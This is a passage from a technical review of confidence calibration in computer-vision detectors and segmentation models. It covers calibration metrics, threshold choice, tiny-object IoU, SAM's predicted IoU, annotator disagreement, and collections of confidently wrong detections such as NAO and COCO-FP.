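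| YOLOv8m | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| DETR | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The YOLO models look almost perfectly calibrated, and their calibration errors are lower at night than on clear days, even though their accuracy (mAP at an IoU of 0.5) fell by more than half. Perhaps their scores fell along with their accuracy. But thousands of boxes with scores near zero can also lower the calibration error, so comparing YOLO with the other models is meaningful only if the same score cut-off was applied to all five.

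DETR's error of 0.58 at night must include much overconfidence. At most 35% of its detections were correct in any class, and scores that are too low can't contribute more to the error than the share of correct detections. If both figures describe the same boxes, scores that are too high therefore account for at least 0.23 of the error. DETR was also a poor detector after training at the same learning rate as the other models, with an mAP of 0.28 on clear scenes against 0.68 for YOLO11m. Given what longer training did for Deformable DETR, the DETR result is weak evidence about DETR-type detectors in general. The Faster R-CNN result is more trustworthy because it agrees with the two earlier studies, which used other photographs and other measures.

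Part of the error may come from the labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) describes fine-tuning RT-DETR and YOLOv8 on soft labels, which assign probabilities to an object's possible classes instead of naming one class as certain. RT-DETR's calibration was consistently better than with ordinary labels, but the improvement was limited.

### The threshold can decide the ranking

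Before 2024, most papers on detector calibration computed D-ECE on detections scored above 0.30 and AP on the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image. Kuzucu and colleagues object that the two figures then describe different sets of boxes, although a user sees only one set. They also show that a fixed threshold of 0.30 favours some detectors. Among the five detectors they compared across all thresholds, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at 0.30 and the best at 0.70. Moving Deformable DETR from 0.30 to its own best thresholds raised its D-ECE from 12.8% to 15.0% but lowered its LaECE from 13.2% to 12.1%. Cal-DETR, a version of the same detector designed for better calibration, did better than a simple recalibration method at 0.30 but worse at every other threshold.

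Choosing the threshold that gives the best result doesn't solve the problem. AP is highest with no threshold, since extra low-scoring boxes can add correct detections at the bottom of the list and do little harm. Park and colleagues found that D-ECE and LaECE₀ are lowest at thresholds close to 1. Neither measure penalizes missed objects, so a detector can get an error near zero by reporting only a handful of obvious ones.

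Their alternative, object-level calibration error (OCE), averages over labelled objects instead of detections. For each object, it averages the class scores of the boxes that overlap it sufficiently, then sums the squared differences from the correct scores. A pedestrian with one box scored 0.8 for "person" and 0 for everything else has an error of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the threshold also keeps a duplicate scored 0.02, the average drops to 0.41 and the error rises to 0.35. A missed pedestrian has an error of 1. The best threshold by this measure was about 0.3 for most of the DETR-type detectors they tested, which supports the old habit, but about 0.5 for UP-DETR.

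However, OCE has a serious gap of its own. It leaves out any box that overlaps no labelled object, such as a "person" box scored 0.9 on a shadow. It is suited to choosing a threshold that keeps the right boxes, but it can't detect confident false alarms on background. Kuzucu and colleagues avoid this by setting the threshold with LRP, which penalises misses as well as false alarms, and then computing LaECE₀ over every remaining box.

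Changing how a test weights images can also reverse a ranking. *Correctness Metric Matters* (Zhang and Su, 2026) measured a YOLOv8 detector on infrared drone images of people, grouped by how clearly the people stood out from the background. D-ECE was lowest for the images with the least contrast when every detection counted equally (0.039, against 0.070 and 0.074 for the other groups), but narrowly highest for them when every image counted equally (0.119, against 0.117 and 0.116). Much of the difference came from a few cluttered images with many detections.

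### Position and size of the box

Küppers and colleagues found the increase in error towards the edges of the image by dividing detections into 512 cells, with eight bins each for score, horizontal position and vertical position. They left out cells with fewer than eight detections. The error also varied with the width and height of the box. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes worse calibration at the edges as a general pattern, but Küppers and colleagues published heat maps only for R-FCN.

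They also constructed an artificial case to show what the ordinary calibration error misses. Lowering all scores equally left an error of 1.1%, while a correction based on position left 2.2%. Yet a map of the image showed that the position-based correction was clearly better, because the uniform one had only made the errors cancel out.

Gilg and colleagues showed that a size bias can reduce accuracy too, because it can put boxes in the wrong order. Treating detections as independent, they proved that expected AP is highest when the boxes most likely to be correct come first. As an invented example, suppose an image has two objects and two detections. A large box scored 0.8 has a 50% chance of being correct, and a small box scored 0.7 has a 90% chance. By their formula, expected AP is

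1/2 × [0.5 + 0.9 × (1 + 0.5)/2] = 0.59.

With the small box first it is 1/2 × [0.9 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9)/2] = 0.69. Neither box has moved.

Their first attempt to remove the bias split the detections of each class into three size groups and replaced each score with the precision of its bin. This lowered the mAP of the detector CenterNet from 40.1 to 35.7, because many boxes now shared one score and the order among them was lost. A smoother correction that mostly kept the order within each size group raised mAP from 40.1 to 40.4.

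They then fitted the correction on COCO's training images and applied it to nine detectors. On COCO's official test, a small version of CenterNet gained the most, rising from 29.7 to 30.3 mAP. A larger CenterNet gained 0.2 and DETR 0.4, while YOLOv5X gained nothing and Faster R-CNN lost 0.1. Better and larger models generally gained less. The 0.6 gain is modest, but it requires no retraining. These changes in mAP measure only the harm that the bias does to the ranking. Faster R-CNN did not improve with the correction, yet it has one of the largest calibration errors in Kuzucu and colleagues' table.

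### Tiny objects

Some of the apparent size bias may come from IoU itself, because the same shift in a box lowers IoU more when the object is small. Consider a predicted box that has the right size but sits 2 pixels too far to one side and 1 pixel too low. For a person filling a box 32 pixels wide and 96 tall, the overlap is 30 × 95 = 2,850 pixels and the IoU is 0.87. For a distant person in a 4-by-12 box, the overlap is 2 × 11 = 22 pixels out of a combined 74, and the IoU is 0.30, so only the smaller box counts as an error. Zhang and Su argue that IoU is therefore a poor test of correctness for tiny objects.

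They propose a measure called normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD), which treats each box as a blurred spot and measures how far apart the two spots are. For boxes of equal size it reduces to

NWD = exp(−distance between centres / C),

where C is a typical object size for the whole collection, 15.6 pixels in their drone images. The shift in the example gives 0.87 for both people. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other person nearby to confuse the match, 83.8% had an NWD above 0.5. Their centres were typically 4.5 pixels off, while a typical person measured 22 pixels from corner to corner. By that standard, many high-scoring "errors" on tiny objects are correct detections.

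But the 83.8% is probably too high. An NWD of 0.5 allows the centres of equal-sized boxes to be almost 11 pixels apart. A box 4 pixels wide could be centred 10 pixels to the side of a person of the same width, without touching them, and still count as correct with an NWD of 0.53. Because C is fixed for the whole collection, the rule is most lenient for the smallest people, for whom IoU is strictest.

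The problem with IoU affects training. Zhang and Su trained the detector with an extra penalty that pulled each score towards the correctness of its box. When IoU defined correctness, the penalty lowered the scores of well-placed boxes on tiny people, and the localisation-aware error rose in all three contrast groups, for example from 0.069 to 0.076 in the lowest-contrast group. They checked the results with a rule based on neither IoU nor NWD, which counted a box as correct if its centre was within 3 pixels of the person's. By that rule, training with NWD removed most of the harm from the IoU penalty, but it left the detector about as well calibrated as one trained without any penalty.

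## Measurements of segmentation scores against correctness

Testing a segmentation model on a hundred small images yields millions of pixel scores to compare with the labels. Most of those pixels are easy to classify. In a medical scan, nearly all pixels usually show healthy tissue that a reasonable model would never mark as a tumour. A calibration error averaged over the whole image therefore mostly measures how well the model scores the background.

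### How background pixels hide the error

In *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision*, Alsaid, Shrestha and Abbas (2026) trained a U-Net, a standard medical segmentation network, to outline lesions in breast ultrasound. On 117 test images, its calibration error was 0.020 over the whole image but 0.169 in the foreground, the part that shows the lesion. Accurate scores across a large background can lower the whole-image error. In a hypothetical image where the lesion fills 10% of the area and the scores are off by 0.17 there and by 0.004 elsewhere, the whole-image error would be 0.1 × 0.17 + 0.9 × 0.004 ≈ 0.021.

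*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* describes an alternative that averages the gaps of all score bins equally instead of weighting each bin by its size. If one bin holds 99,000 background pixels with a gap of 0.005 and another holds 1,000 tumour pixels with a gap of 0.3, the usual size-weighted error is 0.008 and the equal-weight error is 0.15. The equal-weight error is noisier, because a bin with a few pixels counts as much as a bin with a million. Kirscher, Kahl and colleagues (2026) therefore pooled the pixels of all their test images before computing it in *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation*.

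Counting only foreground pixels changes what the error means. Suppose a calibrated model gives 100 pixels a lesion score of 0.7, and 70 of them are lesion. If only true lesion pixels are counted, those 70 remain, all of them lesion, and the score looks 0.3 too low. If Alsaid and colleagues selected pixels by the true outline, part of their error of 0.169 comes from the selection. The figure also doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low.

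*CARD* (2026), which deals with MRI scans, counts only the true foreground and a narrow margin around it. The margin includes the background pixels that a model is most likely to mistake for foreground, but it leaves out any that the model wrongly marks as foreground farther away.

### Where confident pixel errors gather

Segmentation models are especially prone to miscalibration near the edges of objects, in ambiguous structures and on unfamiliar images, according to Kirscher and colleagues. Errors at edges barely affect the usual average over the whole image. For example, in an image 320 pixels square, a round lesion with a radius of 20 pixels has about 500 pixels within 2 pixels of its outline, or 0.5% of the image. If every score in that band were off by 0.9, the whole-image error would rise by only about 0.004.

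*Spatially-Aware Evaluation of Segmentation Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a boundary-aware error that groups pixels by their distance from the true outline instead of by score:

boundary-aware error = Σ_band weight × |mean predicted uncertainty − share of pixels wrong|.

The formula gives the largest weights to bands close to the outline. It compares only one pair of averages per band, so scores that are too high just inside the outline can cancel out scores that are too low just outside it.

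A model's calibration error on a small structure can be very different from its error on the larger region around it. In *Confidence is Not Reliability*, Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) tested two brain-tumour models on scans of 126 patients, averaging the scores over 20 runs with random parts of the network switched off. They measured calibration separately for the whole tumour, its core and the "enhancing" part, which shows up with a contrast agent. One model's scores were too low in all three regions, with errors of 0.232, 0.138 and 0.170. The other model had the smallest of the six errors on the whole tumour (0.091) but a reported error of 0.915 on the enhancing part.

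That last figure is too high to take at face value. Wong and colleagues counted every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) with a score above 0.1, plus every voxel that truly belonged to the region. Below 0.1, only true tumour voxels count, so the scores there look far too low whatever the model does. An error of 0.915 would also require nearly every counted voxel to have a score close to the opposite of the truth. Yet the model's outlines of the enhancing part had a Dice score of 0.714. (The Dice score is twice the area that two regions share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.)

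In the reliability diagram, about 40% of the voxels were enhancing tumour at every score between 0.1 and 0.9, so a voxel scored 0.9 was no more likely to be tumour than one scored 0.2. The model's confidence was also about the same for good and bad outlines, including those with a Dice score below 0.6.

A common test of uncertainty did not show this difference between the models. It measures the probability that a wrong voxel has higher uncertainty than a correct one, which was almost the same for both models (0.977 and 0.975). Easy background probably inflates this measure too, since most correct voxels lie far from any tumour.

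Unlike a detector, a segmenter still scores a lesion it misses, so a miss can also produce a whole patch of confident errors. Alsaid and colleagues' main model had a Dice score below 0.30 on 10 of the 97 images with a lesion.

The other 20 test images showed no lesion, and the number on which the model invented one depended on how training penalised errors along the outline:

| Penalty for outline errors | Lesion-free images with an invented lesion | Dice score on real lesions | Whole-image calibration error |
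|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 of 20 | 0.762 | 0.031 |
| Equal along the outline | 19 of 20 | 0.793 | 0.039 |
| Larger where the model was uncertain | 5 of 20 | 0.762 | 0.020 |

The model that outlined real lesions most accurately also marked the most false ones. An increase from 5 false lesions to 19 raised the whole-image calibration error by less than 0.02. A single pixel scoring above 0.5 where there was no lesion counted as a false lesion, so the counts don't show how high the scores were. Alsaid and colleagues also trained each model only once. They traced most of the remaining false lesions to dark acoustic shadows that look like solid tissue.

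Accuracy does not reliably predict calibration in street scenes. *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) compared models trained on Cityscapes. The most accurate, Mask2Former, was poorly calibrated on Cityscapes itself, although its calibration error grew less than other models' as the test images became less like the training images.

### The class and the outline of a mask

In Mask R-CNN, a widely used instance segmentation model, a mask's score is the highest class score. One part of the network classifies the object and another predicts the mask, so an easily recognised car can score 0.95 even if its mask misses the bonnet.

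*Mask Scoring R-CNN* (2019) compared these class scores with the IoU between predicted and true masks on COCO's validation photographs, and found that the two were not well correlated. The mismatch also lowers accuracy on COCO's metric, because a badly drawn mask with a high class score can rank above a well-drawn one. The paper added a small network that predicts the mask's IoU. Software can then combine this prediction with the class score, for example by multiplying them, so a car with a class score of 0.95 and a predicted IoU of 0.6 would get 0.57.

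A quality score for the outline cannot replace the class score. As *SQA-SAM* (2023) notes of its own method for medical images, such a score misses a well-drawn mask with the wrong label. It also misses an object that has no mask at all. (SAM 3, a text-prompted model, has a separate presence score for whether the requested thing is in the image.)

The pixel scores inside a mask need a separate check. Küppers and colleagues compare them with the share of pixels that belong to the object, not with accuracy. Suppose half the pixels in a box belong to the object, and a model correctly gives those a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The mask is perfect, but it would look underconfident if measured against accuracy, because its accuracy is 100% and its mean score is 0.5. Using the share of object pixels instead, Küppers and colleagues still found that instance segmentation models were miscalibrated.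 They also account for a pixel's position in the box and its distance from the nearest edge, because they expect more uncertainty near edges.

### Predicted and true IoU in the Segment Anything models

The Segment Anything Model (SAM), introduced in *Segment Anything* (2023), outlines whatever a user indicates with a click or a box. It scores each mask by predicting its IoU with the true mask, and has no class score because it doesn't name the object. Because a click can be ambiguous, SAM proposes three masks and normally keeps the one with the highest predicted IoU. *BALD-SAM* (2026) applies the same selection rule to SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3.

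In ordinary photographs, SAM 2's predicted IoU is only a rough guide to true IoU. In *UncertainSAM*, Kaiser, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2025) tested the largest SAM 2 model on COCO and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two, which means a linear relation accounts for about a quarter of the variation in true IoU. They then trained a new network to predict IoU from the model's internal data, and the correlation rose to 0.71. SAM 2 therefore held useful information about mask quality that its score did not reflect, although part of the gain may have come from training the new network on COCO's training photographs.

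Even a weak correlation can help decide which masks a person should check first. Kaiser and colleagues measured how quickly the average IoU rises when someone corrects the masks with the lowest predicted quality first. Their scale runs from 0% for the worst possible order to 100% for the best. On five image collections, SAM's own quality predictions reached 75% to 89%, and the new network's reached 89% to 93%.

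Correlation, however, can't show whether predictions are too high overall, since subtracting 0.2 from every predicted IoU would leave it unchanged. In *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models*, Aburaddaha, El Shair and colleagues (2026) gave the original SAM a box around each of 126 potholes and compared its masks with outlines that people had drawn. The predicted IoU averaged 0.953 and the true IoU 0.780, so SAM was overconfident by 0.173 on average. About a third of the masks had an IoU of 0.75 or less. The correlation was 0.57, not far from the COCO result.

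The selection rule may account for some of this overconfidence. Suppose three masks each have a true IoU of 0.80, and SAM predicts 0.75, 0.80 and 0.90 for them. The predictions are 0.017 too high on average, but SAM keeps the mask with the highest prediction, which is 0.10 too high. Potholes also have gradual edges, so some of the gap may reflect how the annotators chose to draw those edges.

Other tests show that the selection itself is imperfect. *SAMRefiner* (2025) found that choosing masks by predicted IoU gave worse results than choosing them by true IoU. *Queries Knew More Than We Thought* (2026) used the true labels to pick from SAM 3's candidate masks and compared the result with SAM 3's default output:

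| Images | Default IoU | Best single candidate | Best combination found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| CamVid (street scenes) | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| LoveDA (aerial images) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

On Cityscapes, no single candidate mask could match the default output on average, because the default combines several masks. On CamVid and LoveDA, SAM 3 had much better single masks than the output it returned. This result is only indirect evidence about scores, because it shows that better masks were available but not that SAM 3 gave its poor ones a high predicted IoU.

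A single score per mask also doesn't show where the mask is wrong, as Zhou, Toussaint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation*. For example, a predicted IoU of 0.9 for a mask of a fish doesn't show whether the error is in the tail or spread thinly along the outline. To address this, they added pixel-level uncertainty to SAM 2. They found that the relation between uncertainty and error often weakened in unfamiliar domains, even when it held on the training images.

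There is little evidence on predicted IoU for medical images. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) trains a separate model to estimate the quality of SAM's masks, which does not test SAM's own estimate. Alsaid and colleagues ran a SAM-based segmenter on breast ultrasound without adapting it to such images, and it had a Dice score of 0.355 and a whole-image calibration error of 0.137. The calibration error was measured on pixel scores, not predicted IoU. Given the overconfidence on potholes, predicted IoU could plausibly be overconfident on scans too, though perhaps by a quite different amount.

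Even the true IoU can misrepresent how good a mask is. *Segment Anything* points out that a click may have several valid masks. If a user clicks on a shirt that covers 30% of a person's area, and the label covers the whole person, a perfect mask of the shirt has an IoU of only 0.30, so a predicted IoU of 0.95 would look like a serious error. The labels can also have systematic errors, such as edges drawn too loosely, and a model trained on the same kind of labels can raise its IoU by copying them. For these reasons, *Segment Anything* also reports ratings from 1 to 10 by people who judged the masks without comparing them with a labelled mask.

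### When annotators disagree

Expert annotators often draw different outlines of the same tumour. Suppose a model gives a voxel a tumour score of 0.95, and four of five experts mark it as tumour. The prediction is a confident error if the fifth expert's outline is used as the truth, but correct if any of the others is used. *MS-DKC* (2026) warns that treating one annotation as perfect can make a test look more certain than it is.

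Kirscher, Ertl and colleagues (2026), in *TwinTrack*, replace the single truth with the share of experts who mark each voxel as tumour. The target for a voxel that four of five experts mark is 0.8, so a score of 0.95 is 0.15 too high. They derive this target from the aim of matching every expert as closely as possible. For a group of voxels with similar scores, let a_i be the fraction that expert i marks, ā the average of these fractions, N the number of experts and m the score. Then

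Σ_i (m − a_i)² = N × (m − ā)² + a constant.

The constant depends only on how much the experts differ, so the best score is the average, ā.

Disagreement among experts also limits how low the calibration error can go. Following the rules of a public challenge, Kirscher and colleagues computed the error on pancreatic tumours against each expert separately and then averaged the results. If five experts mark 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% of a group of voxels, a score of 0.6 matches their average but differs from the individual experts by 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The error is therefore 0.12, and no other score would lower it.

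Kirscher and colleagues used 40 scans, each outlined by five experts, to adjust a trained model's scores to match the experts' average. They then tested the adjusted scores on 64 other scans. The reliability curve moved much closer to the diagonal, but the calibration error fell only from 0.0156 to 0.0147, because most voxels were easy background with scores near 0. Fitting the scores to a single expert raised the error to 0.0209 and cut the overlap with the experts' combined markings from 0.553 to 0.300, on a scale like the Dice score.

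This comparison may exaggerate the harm from using one expert. Kirscher and colleagues also fitted a separate adjustment to each expert and averaged the five outputs. By their algebra, that should give nearly the same scores as fitting to the experts' average, but the overlap was 0.307, compared with 0.569 when fitting to the average. Some other difference in how they fitted the adjustments probably contributed to the poor results.

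Detectors show a similar benefit from keeping annotators' labels separate. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, combining detectors each trained on one annotator's labels gave better-calibrated scores than combining detectors trained on mixed labels, with no loss of accuracy. The study had only two annotators and a small set of images, so it provides little evidence about how the benefit changes with more annotators.

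Even a score that matches the experts' average predicts only what experts would mark, which can differ from where the tumour is. If all five experts miss the same faint edge, a score of 0 there matches their labels exactly, and only other evidence, such as a tissue sample, could reveal the error.

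## Photographs chosen because a detector was confidently wrong

Researchers have collected individual errors to see what a detector's confident mistakes look like, because calibration errors averaged over thousands of detections don't show this. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) collected 7,500 unedited photographs that two ResNet-50 image classifiers got wrong. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to object detection. The detectors tested are now old, but the collection (NAO) still illustrates confident errors and shows how the choice of photographs can distort a comparison of models.

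### From 1.9 million photographs to 7,934

Lau and colleagues used EfficientDet-D7, one of the most accurate detectors of its time, trained on the 80 classes of COCO. They ran it on the training images of OpenImages, a collection of about 1.9 million photographs with boxes for 600 classes, and looked for two kinds of error among detections that scored above 0.8. In one, the detector's box did not overlap any labelled object with an IoU above 0.5. In the other, the box matched a labelled object but had the wrong class. They ignored missed objects, which were very common in crowded scenes. At least one of the two errors appeared in 43,860 images.

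Some of these apparent errors were probably correct detections, because the OpenImages labels are incomplete. Annotators drew boxes only for classes already listed as present in an image. If the list for a farm photograph includes a pig but not the horse beside it, a correct "horse" box looks like a confident false alarm.

Five people therefore checked each candidate, and a majority vote decided whether the detector was really wrong. They also rejected badly fitting boxes, blurred or partly hidden objects, and depictions of objects, such as a car on a billboard. Only 7,934 images (18.1%) passed. Other annotators then drew boxes around every COCO-class object in these images, and reviewers corrected the boxes.

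About one in 240 OpenImages photographs ended up in NAO, but this doesn't show that EfficientDet-D7 was overconfident, since even a calibrated detector makes some confident errors. Testing for overconfidence would also require a count of the correct detections it scored above 0.8, which NAO omits because it is a collection of errors.

Many of the errors involve a superficial likeness. EfficientDet-D7 labelled a shark "airplane", apparently because its fin resembles a tail, and a coin "clock", since both are round with characters near the rim. It also labelled a rhinoceros "elephant", a tiger "zebra" and a moth "umbrella". COCO has no class for any of these five things, so the right output was no detection. Other errors involve objects that COCO does have classes for, such as a car labelled "motorcycle".

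### Seven detectors on the same photographs

Lau and colleagues then compared the accuracy (mAP) of seven detectors on COCO and NAO. For the last column, they did not count a detection as a false alarm if it matched an object outside COCO's classes.

| Detector | COCO | NAO | NAO, ignoring unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D7 | 53.4 | 13.6 | 26.6 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
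| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 12.8 | 25.4 |
| RetinaNet | 39.2 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 37.9 | 15.2 | 24.6 |
| YOLOv3 | 33.0 | 10.0 | 17.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 21.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 |

EfficientDet-D7's mAP fell by 39.8 points on NAO, a loss of 74.5%. Ignoring unknown objects restores 13.0 points, so they account for roughly a third of the fall. The same calculation gives 30% to 43% for the other detectors, excluding Faster R-CNN. These estimates are probably too low, because a detection can match an unknown object only if someone has drawn a box around that object. The rest of the fall includes wrong labels on known objects, missed objects and poorly placed boxes.

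The mix of images also affects mAP. According to Dataset Ninja, a website that catalogues image collections, 62% of the images in a later release of NAO have no box for any COCO class. If the labels are complete, every detection in those images is a false alarm. Adding such images to a test can lower mAP even if the detector's performance on the other images stays the same.

The figures also depend on the version of the collection. A workshop version of *Natural Adversarial Objects* lists 13,604 labelled objects instead of 9,943, and gives a fall of 68.3% for EfficientDet-D7 instead of 74.5%. The extra labels may have turned some false alarms into correct detections.

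The Faster R-CNN row looks wrong. Its COCO score of 21.2 matches the one Ren and colleagues published for a version built on VGG-16, an older image network. But Lau and colleagues list a model with 42 million parameters, close to the 44 million in Mask R-CNN, which is Faster R-CNN with an added part for masks. If the model they tested was about as accurate on COCO as Mask R-CNN, its mAP fell by about 64%, not the 36.3% they report. That would also explain why it seems to do better on NAO than on COCO once unknown objects are ignored.

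### The effect of choosing photographs by one model's errors

Suppose two equally good detectors, A and B, each make a confident error on one photograph in 100, and 40% of A's errors are on photographs that B also gets confidently wrong. If the test photographs are chosen from A's errors, A fails on all of them and B on only 40%, so B looks far more robust. Choosing them from B's errors would reverse the result.

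The photographs in NAO were chosen because EfficientDet-D7 was confidently wrong about them, so its 74.5% fall exaggerates how much worse it does on unfamiliar photographs in general. It scores below the smaller EfficientDet-D4 on NAO, although it is 4.1 points better on COCO. Lau and colleagues concluded that better accuracy on COCO doesn't necessarily mean better accuracy on NAO, but the most accurate model in their comparison is also the one whose score the selection lowers most. If EfficientDet-D7 and the doubtful Faster R-CNN row are left out and unknown objects are ignored, the other five detectors rank in the same order on both collections, except that RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN, which are close on COCO, swap places.

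The other detectors' results are better evidence, because their errors played no part in the selection. Their mAP, again excluding Faster R-CNN, fell by 60% to 72%, which means many of these photographs are hard for detectors in general. These drops don't show how often such photographs occur. All the detectors were trained on COCO, which probably gave them some of the same weaknesses.

A test in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (Borji, 2022) suggests that most of the fall on NAO comes from choosing difficult photographs rather than from using OpenImages. Borji tested EfficientDet-D7 on 18,299 OpenImages photographs chosen for their classes, not for errors. Its AP was 44.0, only 14% below its 51.2 on COCO. The comparison is imperfect because Borji left out photographs containing people, cars or chairs.

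These drops in mAP don't measure confidence, because mAP depends only on the order of the scores. The only errors known to have scores above 0.8 are those selected from EfficientDet-D7.

### A newer collection of false alarms

In *From COCO to COCO-FP*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a similar collection and tested newer detectors on it. They took photographs from ImageNet, a large collection for training classifiers, and kept those in which the detector Co-DETR reported an object with a score above 0.3. They then removed by hand any photograph that contained an object from COCO's categories. They added the remaining 3,772 photographs, including some of dugongs that Co-DETR labelled as bears, to COCO's 5,000 validation photographs.

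All 26 detectors with a fixed list of classes did worse on the combined set than on COCO alone. Their AP fell by 1.8 points (Cascade R-CNN) to 5.7 points (RT-DETR). Co-DETR, the detector used to select the photographs, lost 3.8 points, so it was not the worst affected here. The falls are much smaller than on NAO partly because more than half of the combined set is ordinary COCO photographs.

Liu and colleagues also checked how much of the drop in AP came from higher-scoring false alarms. A false alarm lowers AP only if it scores higher than a correct detection. For example, if a detector finds both objects in a test with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, its AP is 1. A false alarm at 0.5 leaves this unchanged, but one at 0.7 lowers it to 0.83. For YOLOv9-E, AP fell from 55.6 to 50.2 when the new images were added. Removing the boxes it scored above 0.3 in those images raised AP to 54.5, so these boxes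 caused about four-fifths of the drop. A score of 0.3 is not very confident, but the published examples include false alarms with much higher scores.

### Texture or local shape

To find out why EfficientDet-D7 made its errors, Lau and colleagues swapped random patches within each of its boxes three times, which made the object hard to recognise by shape, and compared the new confidence score with the old one. The score usually changed only modestly, and the detector still labelled a shark "airplane" after the swaps. They concluded that detectors rely heavily on local texture and small parts of objects.

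This agreed with an influential 2019 study by Geirhos and colleagues, which reported that image classifiers favour texture over shape. Their test images combined the shape of one class with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), standard classifiers such as ResNet-50 classify by texture in 70% to 80% of such trials. But the texture also fills the background of these images, and the same models appear to rely more on shape when the background texture is removed.

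People also find the test images unclear. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 participants to identify the shapes and textures. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. A model's choice may therefore depend partly on whether the shape or the texture is easier to make out in each image.

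Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into a grid and shuffled the pieces. With a coarse 3-by-3 grid, which destroys the overall shape, a standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its original accuracy. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%. When they smoothed away much of the texture, it kept 80%. They concluded that the network relied mainly on local shape, although better training reduced this reliance.

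Lau and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations by swapping patches, because a swapped patch can contain a whole fin with its outline intact. The "airplane" error looks like a case of local shape, while the tiger's stripes fit the texture explanation better. Burgert and colleagues tested classifiers, mostly on images that a ResNet-50 already recognised with high confidence, so their results are only indirect evidence about detectors. Kim and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't fully account for fine texture.

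### How much the background matters

A detector that mistook a shark for an aeroplane could have given the label a lower score if it had taken the surrounding water into account. Lau and colleagues tested whether detectors use the background by cutting out the most confidently detected object in each image and placing it on six new backgrounds, including a forest, a road and an underwater scene. Mask R-CNN's scores changed little.

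They also used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributed to a score, on 1,000 images. For most classes, most of the contribution came from inside the box. When EfficientDet-D4 labelled a ceiling fan "airplane", for example, it relied on the blades rather than the lamp in the middle or the surrounding room. The overall result is weaker evidence than the background test, because a large box would contain most of the contribution even if the pixels that mattered were spread evenly over the image.

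Lau and colleagues concluded from these experiments that detectors use context too little. But they compared the scores of matching boxes before and after the change, so the comparison may have left out objects that the detector no longer found.

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) placed objects from COCO photographs on new backgrounds and tested five detectors, including YOLO26. On the backgrounds that least suited the object, the share of objects with any well-placed box, however low its score, fell by 22.5%. Where a box was present both before and after the background changed, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. The background therefore affected whether the detectors found an object much more than how confident they were when they did.

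The effect also appears in unedited COCO photographs, where the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical settings than in moderately typical ones. They also did slightly worse in the most typical settings than in the moderate ones, so a familiar background doesn't always help.

False alarms fell by 33% to 61% across all the new backgrounds, but the design accounts for part of this drop, because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only backgrounds without detectable objects. Their results still support Lau and colleagues on the narrower point that the background has little effect on scores. A detector that has mistaken a shark for an aeroplane may therefore stay confident even though the object is under water.

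### Patterns designed to cause false detections

The objects in NAO fooled a detector by accident, but people can also design printed patterns that make detectors report objects that aren't there. For *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), 20 volunteers photographed 60 such patterns in public places with their phones. In the 1,011 photographs, three detectors reported a false object at the pattern in 17% to 38% of cases, counting only scores above 0.30. The patterns worked much better when the researchers inserted them digitally into other photographs, where the rate was 65% to 77%.

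The detectors reported the class the pattern was meant to imitate in only 2% to 11% of the real photographs. However, the scores of these false detections were distributed much like those of the detectors' other outputs, so raising the operating threshold would remove a similar share of both.

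## Detectors shown objects outside their classes

Lau and colleagues chose their photographs because a detector had got them wrong, so their collection can't show how often detectors label a shark "airplane". A fairer test selects images by their content. Researchers train a detector on a fixed list of known classes, run it on images that contain only other things, and count the boxes that score above the operating threshold. Each of those boxes is an error, because the detector can name only known classes.

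*Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran this test on two copies of the detector YOLOv10. One was trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL-VOC (VOC), a collection of everyday photographs, and the other was trained on the classes of BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The test used about 1,000 images of things that resemble known classes and about 1,000 of less similar things. The VOC copy reported 991 objects in the similar images and 431 in the others. The driving copy reported 708 in the similar images and 641 in the others.

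Such errors are therefore common in images of unknown objects. But the test leaves out every correct detection, so the counts don't show that either detector is overconfident in ordinary use.

### What training on background covers

Dhamija and colleagues observed in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (2020) that detectors mistake objects outside their classes for known ones and often give them very high scores. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues repeat this observation in *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025). Earlier work had already tried to measure a detector's uncertainty about such objects with dropout sampling, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off.

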